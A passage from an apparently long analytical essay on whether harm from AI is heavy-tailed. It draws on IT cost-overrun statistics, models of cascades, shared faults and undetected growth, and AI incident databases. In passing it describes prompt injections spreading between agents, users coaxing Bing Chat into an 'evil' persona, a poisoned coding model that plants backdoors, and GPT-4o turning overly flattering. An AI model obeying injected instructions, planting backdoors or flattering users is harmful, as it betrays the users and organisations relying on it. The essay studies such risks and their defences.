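Small projects may have created the tail, because a small budget is easy to exceed many times over. The largest cost ratio in the sample came from a 1,500-dollar workflow project.

Leaving out the workflow job would raise the tail exponent only from 1.30 to 1.31, because the estimate uses logarithms. An exponent of 1.30 implies that if each of the 495 ratios is divided by the threshold, the logarithms of the results add up to about 381. The workflow job contributes 4.9 of that.

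Flyvbjerg and colleagues divided the sample into three equal groups by budget and found similar tails in all three, so small budgets evidently don't create the tail. They may still make it somewhat heavier, because the comparison could miss a small difference. If the 495 extreme projects were spread evenly, each group would contain 165 of them and its exponent would have a standard error of about 0.1. The exponents of two groups would then have to differ by nearly 0.3 for the difference to be significant.

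Mixing different kinds of projects can also produce what looks like a heavy tail. Suppose the ratio of actual cost to budget is normally distributed with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 for nine projects in ten, and with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.3 for the rest. About one project in 7,400 would then cost more than 1.9 times its budget, compared with about one in a hundred billion under a single normal distribution with the same overall spread. Each group is thin-tailed, but the pooled data would have far too many large overruns for a normal distribution.

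To check for this, the researchers compared the tails of several groups:

| Grouping | p-value for a difference |
|---|---|
| Budget (thirds) | 0.863 |
| Project type, such as supply chain or human resources | above 0.092 for every comparison |
| Source (US federal government or participating firms) | 0.648 |
| Duration (short, medium or long) | 0.933 |
| Organisations with one project or with several | 0.492 |

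None of the differences is significant, and each group still has a heavy tail of its own, so the overall heavy tail is unlikely to come simply from mixing large and small projects, or projects of different types.

The data could still mix groups that differ in ways nobody recorded, such as how carefully each organisation prepares its estimates. The contrast between the two organisations that Eveleens and Verhoef studied suggests that organisations can differ greatly. The extreme overruns would still be real, but a careful organisation would face less risk than the pooled data suggest.

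### Finite budgets

No sponsor has unlimited money, so cost ratios can't follow a power law for ever. Clauset and colleagues describe a version with a cut-off, in which the density is multiplied by an exponential factor:

$$f(x) \propto x^{-(a+1)}e^{-\lambda x}$$

A power law with an exponential cut-off behaves like an ordinary power law for values well below 1/λ but falls off quickly beyond that, so its mean and variance are finite. It fitted significantly better than the pure power law for nearly a dozen of the 24 datasets tested, including earthquakes and forest fires. The 2022 article formally compares the power law with the lognormal, so it is an open question whether a cut-off would also improve the fit for IT projects.

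Capping the ratio of cost to budget affects the average much more when the tail exponent is low. For projects that cost more than double their budgets, a cap of 280, roughly the largest ratio on record, gives an average ratio of 6.7 if the exponent is 1.3. Raising the cap tenfold to 2,800 increases that average to 7.7. With an exponent of 0.92, the same change increases the average from 11.3 to 18.1.

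The mean is finite in both cases, but at 0.92 it depends heavily on an unknown limit. A distribution with an infinite mean can describe IT overruns only over a limited range.

### Costs, effort and schedules

Flyvbjerg and colleagues had data on working time (effort) and duration for some of the projects and fitted power laws to these too:

| Ratio of actual to estimated | Projects | Threshold | Density exponent | Tail exponent |
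|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 2.00 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Effort | 158 | 1.49 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Schedule | 962 | 1.08 | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Schedule overruns have the lightest tail, and their exponent implies a finite variance. This makes sense, because a ten-month project that took ten times as long as planned would last more than eight years, and its sponsor would probably cancel it before then. The evidence for effort is weak, since there are only 158 projects and even fewer above the threshold. For effort and schedules, the researchers also used a more lenient p-value cut-off of 0.05 instead of 0.1.

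Even for the same IT projects, the exponent depends on what is measured, which is another reason not to apply the figure of 1.3 to harm from AI.

### Other datasets

No other team seems to have published a direct critique of the 2022 fit or repeated it on a comparable sample. The other datasets on project overruns are smaller or measure something slightly different, and they don't all fit the same formula.

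In a 2006 article that Flyvbjerg and colleagues discuss, Little examined 106 software projects at one company. On average, the projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst overran by nearly 700 percent. Little concluded that the ratios of actual to estimated duration were lognormal. This doesn't contradict a power law for costs, since schedules have a milder tail and a sample of 106 is too small to distinguish a lognormal distribution from a power law.

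Jørgensen, in *How to identify risky IT projects*, describes a typical distribution of software cost overruns in which 30 percent of projects at least double their budgets, nearly three times the share in the 2022 sample. The largest 10 percent of overruns make up half of the total, and the largest 20 percent make up four fifths. A pure power law would need a tail exponent of 1.43 to produce the first share and 1.16 to produce the second, so no single exponent fits both, but the distribution is still very uneven. Jørgensen also shows the pattern within a single project, where most tasks took less work than estimated but a few large overruns left the total estimate 15 percent too low.

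Overruns were much milder in 338 fixed-price projects at Adesso, a German software company. Shape of Code's *Small team estimating in story points; a project dataset* (2023), a page of blog posts about software data, includes an analysis of these projects that uses the cost performance index, the budgeted cost of the completed work divided by its actual cost. The mean was 1.02 and the standard deviation 0.3, so the average project was close to budget on this measure.

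But this index is poorly suited to detecting a heavy tail. For a finished project it is the inverse of the cost ratio, so every overrun scores between 0 and 1. A project that costs ten times its budget scores 0.1 and one that costs a hundred times its budget scores 0.01, a difference that barely affects the standard deviation. The Adesso figures show that one company kept most of its projects under control, but they can't rule out a few extreme overruns.

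Shape of Code also points out that projects often have several estimates, made at different times. An estimate can't be lower than the amount already spent, so one made after half the final cost has been spent can't produce a ratio above 2. Records that replace the original budget with a later one therefore make the tail look thinner than it was.

Evidence from outside IT is just as divided. In *The Fractal Nature of Cost Risk*, Smart (2012) fitted a power law to cost growth on NASA missions and found a tail exponent of 3.07, which means a much thinner tail than for IT. About 2 percent of the missions exceeded their budgets by more than 180 percent. The power law predicted 3.1 percent, the lognormal 1.0 percent and the normal distribution 0.1 percent, so the power law overestimated the share by about as much as the lognormal underestimated it. Smart obtained the exponent by drawing a line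 through points on logarithmic axes, a method that Clauset and colleagues advise against. Smart also notes that the power law poorly describes the middle of the distribution, where organisations usually set their budgets.

An article in *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #108* (2025) examines cost growth in separate parts of defence programmes, such as system testing. A lognormal distribution fitted better than a Weibull, another common distribution for skewed data, but both deviated from the data in the right tail.

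### A heavy tail under either formula

A simple calculation shows, without assuming a power law or a lognormal, that the tail of IT overruns is heavy. The 4,677 cost ratios average 1.8, so they add up to about 8,400. The 495 projects that more than doubled their budgets therefore have an average ratio of at most about 17, even if all the others cost nothing. If their tail were exponential with that average, the chance of any ratio above 280 would be about four in a million. The sample contains one ratio above 280 and another of almost 240. Unless both are recording errors, the tail must be heavier than exponential.

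The choice of formula matters more beyond the range of the data than within it. Among projects that cost more than ten times their budgets, the fitted power law implies that 5 percent exceed a hundred times. The lognormal fitted to the same projects implies 11 percent, so it has the heavier tail over this range. Under both formulas, about a quarter of a percent exceed a thousand times. At ten thousand times budget, far beyond any project on record, the power law's probability is ten times the lognormal's.

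## Theory and simulation: what could make AI harm heavy-tailed

Knowing what causes extreme overruns would help predict overruns larger than any on record. It would also help us judge whether to expect the same pattern in harm from AI. In their 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed a cause and tested it in a computer simulation.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues draw on a model of forest fires. Lightning strikes one random cell of a grid, and the fire spreads to every neighbouring cell that contains trees. Most fires burn a few cells, but a strike on a large connected patch burns all of it. In physics, self-organised criticality means that a system drifts, without tuning, into a state where a small event can set off a chain reaction of almost any size. They argue that IT projects also drift into this state, because links between components accumulate as requirements change and nobody can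 plan every link.

### A simulated IT project

Each simulated project has 300 components, close to the 273 applications that an earlier researcher counted in one division of a European bank. Each component is expected to cost one unit. 148 components affect no others, 150 affect between one and five others, one hub affects 75, and another hub affects 25. In each run, one random component overruns by between 0.1 and 280 units, with every amount equally likely. The full overrun passes to every component that depends on that one, then to every component that depends on those, and so on.

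If overruns did not spread, the highest possible cost ratio would be

$$\frac{300 + 280}{300} \approx 1.93$$

so no project could even double its budget. With spreading, 5,000 runs produced a tail that Flyvbjerg and colleagues fitted with a density exponent of 2.5, or a tail exponent of 1.5, for cost ratios above 28.7. A project reaches that level only if its extra costs exceed 27.7 × 300 = 8,310 units. Even at the maximum overrun of 280 units each, that takes 30 components, so chain reactions must have produced the whole of the fitted tail.

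The simulation therefore shows that dependence between components can turn evenly spread overruns into extreme ones. It is much weaker evidence that this happens in real projects, because the researchers chose the hubs and the range of overruns themselves. Earlier studies of real systems gave some support for the hubs, as they had found a few components with far more links than the rest. The upper limit of 280 for single components is the largest cost ratio of any whole project in the researchers' data. They acknowledge that they had no theory or data on how much of an overrun passes from one component to the next.

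The power law fits the simulated data less well than the real data, with a p-value of 0.07, below the cut-off of 0.1 that Clauset and colleagues recommend. Across bootstrap samples, the tail exponent averaged 1.7 with a standard deviation of 2.0, so the estimate is very imprecise. The simulated tail starts at almost 29 times the budget, compared with double the budget for the real one. Every simulated run includes an overrun, so no simulated project can finish under budget, although many real ones do.

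### Chain reactions between AI systems

Chain reactions could also happen after deployment, when one AI system acts on the output of another. This is becoming more common with AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) describe prompt injections (malicious instructions hidden in text that an AI system reads) that can spread from agent to agent. They also describe a feedback loop from 2023, in which users coaxed Microsoft's Bing Chat into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts, which made the persona easier to bring out again. So far, they write, self-spreading attacks have appeared only in research demonstrations, and odd behaviour in groups of agents has not lasted long or caused catastrophic losses.

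A simple model shows when such chains have a heavy tail. Suppose each failure directly triggers *R* further failures on average. A chain that starts with one failure then has an average total size of

$$1 + R + R^2 + R^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}, \quad R < 1$$

If the number of further failures is random and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, the chance of a long chain depends heavily on *R*:

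| Further failures per failure (*R*) | Average chain | Chance of more than 100 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | less than one in a billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1.7% |
| 1 | infinite | about 8% |

At *R* = 1, the chain length follows a power law with a tail exponent of 0.5. When *R* is below 1, the power law holds only up to a certain length, beyond which the probability falls off exponentially. When *R* is above 1, many chains still die out early, but the rest spread through much of the network. A power law over the whole range therefore requires *R* to be very close to 1.

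The simulated IT projects do not meet this condition. They have 450 links among 300 components, so if the links lead to random components, *R* starts at 1.5. The number of links is also fixed, so the simulation does not organise itself. In the forest model, by contrast, trees grow back between fires until separate patches join up, which keeps returning the forest to the critical state. Something similar could happen with AI if companies kept connecting systems until failures began to spread, and only then added safeguards. That is plausible, but it is a guess about how companies behave.

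### One model behind many products

AI systems can fail together without being connected, because many rely on the same underlying model. Gen Re's *Risk You Can Price, Uncertainty You Cannot* illustrates this with an imaginary insurer with 10,000 policyholders. About 2 percent of them, or 200, have a contained cyber incident each year, at an average cost of $250,000. If the incidents are independent, the number per year has a standard deviation of only 14.

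Now suppose 4,000 of the policyholders use the same AI coding assistant, and somebody poisoned its model so that it recommends code with a hidden backdoor. A single fault could then cause 4,000 incidents at once. The reinsurer Gen Re points out that insurers have no record of such an event from which to estimate its probability.

Actuaries have a standard way to describe this, called a common-shock model. *Loss modelling from first principles*, by Parodi, Thrumble and colleagues, explains that losses in such a model usually arrive at a normal rate but occasionally arrive at a much higher one. Suppose the shared fault strikes in one year out of 20 on average and adds 4,000 incidents to the usual 200. The average is then 400 incidents a year, with a standard deviation of about 870. If the incidents were independent and had the same average, the standard deviation would be about 20.

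However, the possible totals form two clusters, one around 200 and one around 4,200, with almost nothing in between or beyond, so this is not a power law. A power law would require faults to reach groups of many different sizes, and AI faults may well do so. A badly written instruction affects one company's chatbot, a bug in a popular tool affects thousands of companies, and a flaw in a leading model could affect millions of people. If the number of users per component followed a power law and each component were equally likely to fail, the number of people affected per fault would have the same tail exponent.

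The top of that range depends on how concentrated the market is. Trout and colleagues report that three providers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for over 80 percent of deployments. They cite Menlo Ventures' *2025* (2025), a survey of 495 decision-makers at US companies, which puts the three firms' share at 88 percent. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated shares of company spending on connecting their own software to language models, which differ somewhat from shares of deployments. Langfuse's *State of LLMs September 2025* (2025) puts the three firms' share at about 76 percent on its platform, which developers use to monitor AI applications.

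Both sources show a concentrated market but differ on who leads it. Menlo Ventures gives Anthropic 40 percent and OpenAI 27 percent, while Langfuse gives OpenAI 55 percent and Anthropic 7 percent. A fault at the largest provider might therefore reach around half of the market. These shares are a poor guide to how much harm it would do, because they measure spending or usage rather than how many people depend on the answers.

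Trout and colleagues mention two things that limit such failures. Each provider offers several families of models that tend to fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a second provider as a backup. A backup helps when a model goes offline, because the outage is obvious, but not when the model keeps running and gives plausible but wrong answers, since nothing prompts the developer to switch.

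### Harm that multiplies

Harm can be very uneven even without chain reactions or shared faults, because its total is a product of several factors. A faulty system for assessing benefit claims, for example, does a certain amount of harm per person each week, to a certain number of people, over a certain number of weeks:

$$\text{total harm} = \text{harm per person per week} \times \text{people} \times \text{weeks}$$

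Total harm should be roughly lognormal, because multiplying many influences together tends to produce a lognormal distribution. Three factors are few for this approximation, but their product is exactly lognormal if each factor is lognormal.

Suppose each factor is lognormal with σ = 1, so about two thirds of its values lie within a factor of 2.7 of the median. If the factors are independent, the variances of their logarithms add, so the product of the three has σ = √3, or about 1.73. The worst 1 percent of incidents would then cause 28 percent of all harm, compared with 9 percent if only one factor varied.

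The factors may not be independent in practice. If widely used systems attract more scrutiny, their faults may not last as long, which would make total harm less uneven. Total harm would be more uneven if the most widely used systems also make the most serious decisions.

This mechanism requires the fewest assumptions and would apply to almost any product that many people use. It makes it quite believable, even before looking at data, that a few incidents cause a large part of the total harm from AI, which is the modest claim. But multiplication alone gives no reason to expect an infinite mean, because the mean of a lognormal distribution is always finite.

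### Harm that grows until somebody notices

AI harm could have a heavier tail if it grows for as long as a fault goes unnoticed. Parodi and colleagues found that random growth is a natural explanation for power laws in insurance losses. In the version here, the growth rate is steady, but growth stops at a random time.

Suppose a fault initially causes harm x₀, and the total grows exponentially at a rate *g* per week until somebody discovers the fault and stops it. In each week, discovery has the same chance, at a rate *d*. After *t* weeks, the harm and the chance that the fault is still undiscovered are

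$$H(t) = x_0e^{gt}, \qquad P(T>t) = e^{-dt}$$

The harm exceeds *x* only if the fault lasts longer than ln(*x*/x₀)/*g* weeks. Putting that time into the second formula gives

$$P(H>x) = e^{-d\ln(x/x_0)/g} = \left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-d/g}$$

This is a Pareto distribution with tail exponent *d*/*g*. The power law comes from combining exponential growth in harm with an exponentially distributed stopping time, though neither is a power law itself.

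With *d* = 0.2 per week, discovery takes five weeks on average. The table compares two growth rates:

| | *g* = 0.1 per week | *g* = 0.2 per week |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent | 2 | 1 |
| Median final harm | 1.4 x₀ | 2 x₀ |
| Mean final harm | 2 x₀ | infinite |
| Chance of more than 100 x₀ | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

Doubling the growth rate increases the typical harm by only about 40 percent but makes a hundredfold disaster a hundred times as likely. Someone who tracked only ordinary incidents could easily miss the change.

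Actual growth may be slower than in either column. Trout and colleagues estimate that usage of the most advanced AI systems grew by roughly 350 percent a year between 2023 and 2025. If the harm from a fault grew at that pace, *g* would be about 0.03 per week. The tail exponent would then be about 7 if faults took five weeks on average to discover, and would fall to 1 only if they took about 35 weeks. However, a single product or a self-copying attack can spread much faster than the market as a whole.

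The model assumes that growth stays exponential, which may not hold because a product eventually runs out of new users. If harm instead grew by the same amount each week, its tail would be exponential, which is thinner than a power law's.

The other assumption is that a large harm is no easier to discover than a small one. Suppose instead that the discovery rate starts at *d* and rises in proportion to the harm. The chance that harm exceeds *x* is then

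$$P(H>x) = \exp\left[-\frac{d}{g}\left(\frac{x}{x_0}-1\right)\right]$$

With *d* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.1, the chance of harm above ten times x₀ drops from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 66 million. The chance of very large harm therefore depends heavily on how visible a fault is. Every user a chatbot insults can report the fault. But when a scoring model rates some applicants slightly too low, each of them sees only their own result, so the fault may be as hard to spot after a million decisions as after a thousand.

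### Crossing a threshold

Harm builds up in the mechanisms described so far, but *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) considers systems that change suddenly. The model has a control parameter, here called *u*, that fluctuates at random. It might represent computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks on the system; Perrier doesn't specify which. The system is stable and does no harm until *u* exceeds a critical value, u_c. It then jumps to a different state, and the harm depends on the distance between *u* and u_c.

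Whether this gives a heavy tail depends on how harm changes with that distance, and Perrier's paper includes two opposite versions. In one, harm is greatest immediately past the threshold:

$$Y = (u-u_c)^{-s}$$

Harm then exceeds *y* whenever *u* lands within a distance of *y* to the power −1/*s* above the threshold. If *u* is about equally likely to land anywhere close to the threshold, the chance of landing within that distance is proportional to it, so harm has a power-law tail with exponent 1/*s*, whatever the distribution of *u* looks like elsewhere. But it is hard to see why an AI system that barely crosses a threshold should do more damage than one that goes far beyond it.

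In the other version, harm increases with distance:

$$Y = (u-u_c)^{s}, \qquad P(Y>y) = P\left(u > u_c + y^{1/s}\right)$$

This is more intuitive, but the tail now depends on how often *u* takes extreme values. If harm is proportional to the size of the jump, *s* is one half in Perrier's main example. Twice the harm then requires *u* to be four times as far past the threshold. If *u* is normally distributed, harm has a thinner tail than *u*, and if *u* follows a power law, harm does too, but with twice the tail exponent.

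Perrier's theorem assumes that the extra distance needed for a given level of harm shrinks to zero as the harm grows. This holds only in the first version, but the proof ends with the formula for the second, where the distance grows without limit. Perrier does note that the result needs a suitable distribution for the control parameter. A threshold doesn't by itself make harm heavy-tailed, though a sudden jump can be dangerous.

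### What keeps harm small

Other mechanisms make heavy tails less likely. The AI Safety Book's *Tail Events and Black Swans* contrasts forest fires with shark attacks, which are thin-tailed because a shark cannot usually attack many people at once. Many AI errors resemble shark attacks, in that a wrong answer to one customer does not normally make the next customer's answer worse.

The total harm from many small, independent errors is very predictable. Suppose a system makes a million decisions a day, gets one in a thousand wrong, and causes 10 dollars of harm with each error. The average daily harm is 10,000 dollars with a standard deviation of about 316 dollars, so a day with twice the usual harm would practically never happen. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake on similar inputs, so real errors are not fully independent. Still, many errors are specific to one user's question,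 and the total harm from those is predictable in this way.

Companies can also limit what a system can do. A refund agent that needs approval for anything above 500 dollars cannot lose a million in one transaction. Such a cap cuts off the tail for single transactions, but not for faults that affect many customers at once. If 4,000 companies use the same faulty model and each caps its loss at a million dollars, together they could still lose four billion.

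Human checks reduce the number of incidents, but not necessarily the heaviness of the tail. If reviewers catch nine out of ten harmful decisions regardless of severity, small and large incidents both become a tenth as common, and the tail exponent stays the same. To make the tail thinner, reviewers have to catch a higher share of serious cases than of minor ones, for example by spending most of their time on decisions that are hard to reverse.

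Circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when something looks wrong, act on the tail more directly. In the chain-reaction model, lowering *R* from 0.9 to 0.5 shortens the average chain from ten failures to two and nearly eliminates chains of more than 100. Trout and colleagues write that existing defences, such as limits on how often software can call a model, mainly protect individual organisations. They propose breakers that would slow down or isolate whole populations of agents, much as stock exchanges halt trading.

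Concentration lets a fault spread to everyone, but it also lets a correction spread quickly. When OpenAI found in 2025 that an update had made its GPT-4o model too flattering, it withdrew the update within about a week. In the growth model, discovering and fixing faults twice as fast doubles the tail exponent, which exactly offsets a doubling of the growth rate. But a recall cannot undo harm that has already happened, and nobody can recall a model that users have downloaded to their own computers. Menlo Ventures estimates that such open models make up 11 percent of enterprise use.

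In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor emphasise defences of this kind. They argue that companies have commercial reasons to keep AI under control, and they recommend methods from safety engineering, including circuit breakers and fail-safes that return a malfunctioning system to a safe state. They also favour building society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it over confining powerful AI to a few organisations, because that would create single points of failure. Their argument gives reasons to expect fewer and smaller accidents, but they make no claim about the statistical distribution of harm, so it neither supports nor contradicts a power law.

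### Can testing remove the tail?

Wentworth's *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that fixing problems as they appear, which is how developers usually improve a product, fails when most of the risk is in the tail. Wentworth imagines a fire insurer with revenue of 2.5 million dollars a month and claims that follow a power law. After each large fire, the insurer finds a way to prevent that kind of fire. After a few decades, it has eliminated the 5-million-dollar claims that came about once a year and the 25-million-dollar claims that came about once a decade. According to Wentworth, its expected profit is still minus infinity, because the rarest and largest fires were always the problem.

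Those figures do not lead to that conclusion. If claims become five times as large each time they become ten times as rare, the tail exponent is

$$a = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 5} \approx 1.43$$

The density exponent is then 2.43, but in Wentworth's own calculation the mean is infinite only if the exponent is 2 or less. The yearly 5-million-dollar claim costs an average of 5 million dollars a year, the 25-million claim 2.5 million, the next size up 1.25 million, and so on. The total is 10 million dollars a year, well below the insurer's revenue of 30 million. If the insurer eliminates the first two kinds of fire, it removes 7.5 million dollars a year, or three quarters of the expected loss from large fires.

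The argument does work when the tail exponent is 1 or below. If claims became ten times as large each time they became ten times as rare, every size would contribute equally to the expected loss, and removing the first two sizes would still leave an infinite sum. So whether fixing problems as they appear can remove most of the risk depends on the tail exponent, which nobody knows for AI harm. Even with an exponent of 1 or below, as some readers of the essay objected, an insurer's losses cannot exceed the total of its policy limits.

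Wentworth's other example is a self-driving car with 100 subsystems. Wentworth calculates that if any six can interact to cause a new problem, problems can occur in 100⁶, or a trillion, places. Counting each group of six once gives about 1.2 billion, which is still far too many to fix one at a time. One commenter replied that real failures look simpler, such as a car mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. Having a huge number of possible failures does not make them likely.

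The commenter also argued that large technology companies release software with bugs, fix them later and still create a great deal of value. In this view, a product becomes useful once its failure rate drops below some threshold, and in some fields testing can get it there. Wentworth answered that such software is not highly reliable and does not need to be, because its bugs rarely kill anyone. He argued that truly reliable software depends on more systematic methods, such as mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification.

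The two sides were partly discussing the variety of rare failures rather than the severity of single incidents. Wentworth explained in the comments that long-tail problems mostly come from many unrelated rare failures, each with limited consequences, and made an exception for risks to humanity's survival. A car that can fail in a billion unusual ways may be too dangerous to use even if no single crash kills more than a few people. Its failures would be hard to eliminate through testing, but the distribution of harm per crash could still be thin-tailed.

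## What AI incident databases can and cannot show

Public lists of AI incidents are the closest equivalent to the records of IT projects. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which covers alleged harms and near misses involving AI systems. Volunteers submit reports, mainly news articles, which editors check and group by event. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) counted 1,460 incidents built from 5,866 submissions, 84 percent of which came from 123 named contributors.

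An IT project's cost overrun can be calculated from its budget and final cost, but records of AI incidents depend on what journalists reported. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found in *From Incidents to Insights* that some incidents had a single media report and one had 58. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the database's editors often don't know how many people an incident harmed. Sometimes nobody can find out, because the relevant data no longer exist.

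The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a larger monitor, in which a language model sorts clusters of news articles. It listed 9,218 incidents by the middle of 2026, but many were duplicates or general stories about a trend. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged both databases with a third. After it screened the OECD's entries and combined duplicates, only 9,001 incidents since 2016 remained across all three.

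### Ratings by a language model

The MIT AI Incident Tracker adds severity ratings to the AI Incident Database. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it covers 1,600 incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the first version, in which a language model summarised the reports on each incident and listed the harms. In a separate step, the model rated the severity of each harm using only this list, because commentary in the original reports had led to wrong ratings.

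The tracker now rates 13 types of harm, up from 10, each on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The criteria below come from an expert survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group that adapted its scale from Mylius's work, so the tracker's own thresholds may differ somewhat.

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | none to minor injuries | under $10,000 |
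| 2 Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4 Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5 Catastrophic | over 1 million deaths or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

Published counts for each level are patchy. The most recent are in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026), which analysed 1,498 incidents exported from the tracker in June 2026. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents were rated 1 and ten were rated 5. The first figure is a poor measure of small losses because level 1 also includes incidents with no reported direct financial harm (MIT AI Risk Initiative, *Harm Taxonomy*).

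The second figure is doubtful. If level 5 means a loss of at least $100 billion, those ten incidents cost at least a trillion dollars in total. It seems more likely that the tracker uses lower thresholds or that some of the ratings are wrong.

Errors are common enough to matter. In spot checks of the tool's first version, Mylius found that its severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in roughly 20 percent of incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has since improved the tool and reports that it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but says that a systematic validation study is not yet complete.

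Human ratings also have problems. In an early set of ratings on the AI Incident Database, raters marked 6 incidents as severe and 16 as unclear or unknown. Their definition of "severe" included cases where people were almost killed, so a near miss could get the same rating as a fatal accident.

### A scale that stops at five

An AI failure that caused a loss of $100 billion and one that caused a loss of $10 trillion would both be rated 5. Replacing the first with the second could multiply the total loss many times over without changing any rating in the database. The ratings therefore contain no information about the part of the tail where it matters most whether the mean is finite or infinite.

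The lower levels are also coarse. Losses of $2 million and $90 million both score 3, and level 4 for physical harm covers anything from about a hundred deaths to a million.

Analysts could still get a rough tail exponent by counting the incidents in each dollar band. With an exponent of 1, losses above $1 million should be a hundredth as common as losses above $10,000. But a few rating errors would spoil the estimate. Suppose that 300 of 1,500 incidents cost more than $10,000 and that 3 of those cost more than $1 million, which matches an exponent of 1. If the language model rates 12 of the other 1,200 incidents two points too high, the counts become 312 and 15. The estimated exponent is then

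$$\frac{\ln(312/15)}{\ln 100} \approx 0.66$$

Errors in fewer than 1 percent of the ratings would make the tail look far heavier than it is. There are hundreds of small incidents for every large one, so even if only a tiny share of the small ones are mistakenly rated as large, they can outnumber the real large ones.

### What the Gini studies measure

A Gini index usually measures how unevenly people share something, such as income. It is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. With the actual loss from each incident, analysts could calculate a Gini index of losses, and for a Pareto distribution this index would be directly related to the tail exponent:

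$$G = \frac{1}{2a-1}, \quad a>1$$

An exponent of 1.3 gives an index of about 0.63, and an exponent of 3 gives 0.2.

Giudici and colleagues had ratings instead of losses, so they calculated a different index. They treated the five severity levels as the people and the number of incidents at each level as income. The index is high when most incidents have the same rating, whatever that rating is.

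They also combined three sets of ratings, which the tracker calls pathways: one for direct harm, one for indirect or secondary harm, and one for harm inferred from the incident's description. If every incident had the same rating in all three pathways, the index would be 0.4619, whether that rating was negligible or catastrophic.

The table compares this index with the average direct rating for each type of harm:

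| Type of harm | Gini index of rating counts | Average direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.461 | 1.00 |
| Infrastructure | 0.459 | 1.01 |
| Property | 0.450 | 1.06 |
| Physical | 0.438 | 1.14 |
| Democracy | 0.420 | 1.14 |
| Financial | 0.391 | 1.34 |
| Differential treatment | 0.387 | 1.33 |
| Privacy | 0.378 | 1.37 |
| Civil rights | 0.370 | 1.40 |
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 1.65 |

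The two columns are in almost exactly opposite order. Ratings for environmental harm are the most concentrated because AI incidents hardly ever involve such harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity* reports that only one incident in an earlier version of the tracker was rated above 1 for direct environmental damage.

Giudici and colleagues suggest that the types of harm with the highest index may deserve closer examination, but acknowledge that a high index doesn't by itself mean the harm is more severe or affects more people. The way the index works makes it a poor guide to where the worst incidents are.

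The average ratings in the table come from another measure in the same article, called AIH. Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, introduced AIH to rank types of harm without relying on precise severity scores, which they considered arbitrary. For ratings from 0 to 5, however, it works out as

$$\text{AIH} = \frac{2 \times \text{average rating} + 1}{12}$$

so it is really an average rating in another form. It treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, although in dollars the second step is vastly larger.

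In 2025, Vei and colleagues applied AIH to human annotations of incidents from the AIAAIC repository, another public collection, and found that severity was most concentrated in political and physical harms. In the tracker data, though, AIH for direct harm is highest for malicious content, and physical harm ranks seventh out of ten. The ranking evidently depends a good deal on which incidents analysts use and who rates them.

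Neither measure can replace a tail exponent, because a rating of 4 does not mean twice as much harm as a rating of 2. Two sets of incidents could have identical ratings, and so identical scores on both measures, even if the distribution of harm had a thin tail in one and an infinite mean in the other.

### Has anyone fitted a tail?

No study seems to have fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the deaths, financial losses or numbers of people affected in AI incidents, at least among those easy to find. Trout and colleagues write that the losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if nobody tries to control the most extreme risks, but this is a judgement about the future rather than the result of a statistical fit.

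A rough attempt may be possible because the tracker's data include fields for the number of people involved, although Giudici and colleagues did not use them in their indices. But such numbers can be very uncertain, as Mengesha and colleagues found when they searched the AI Incident Database for cases where chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. A language model matched 12 entries for 2025 and estimated that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms.

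Almost all of those harms came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking and the other about harmful chatbot personas on several platforms. Six of the other entries described individual people, and three described safety tests. The 12 entries would look extremely heavy-tailed if plotted by size, but only because the database mixes reports about individuals with statistics about whole populations.

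### One failure, one entry or many

Editors must decide where one incident ends and the next begins, and splitting a failure into more entries makes the tail look thinner. Paeth and colleagues describe separate entries for individual Tesla crashes and a single entry for an official investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents.

The problem is worse for software that repeats the same mistake for many users. A translation program with a gender bias may produce millions of biased sentences. Paeth and colleagues propose treating such repetitions as "variants" of one known incident, which keeps the database manageable. But counting only the main entry would then record a harm to millions as a single event of unknown size.

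The OECD's monitor tends to count one incident as several. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a lawsuit that makes the news months after an accident can appear as a new incident. For the self-harm search, Mengesha and colleagues found 77 matching entries for 2025. After removing duplicates and general stories, they had three individual cases, with four people harmed. Allmendinger and colleagues avoided splitting incidents by counting each continuing episode, including any later lawsuits, as one. That rule is reasonable, but it counts a ten-year scandal the same as a crash that lasts seconds.

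### Which harms reach the record

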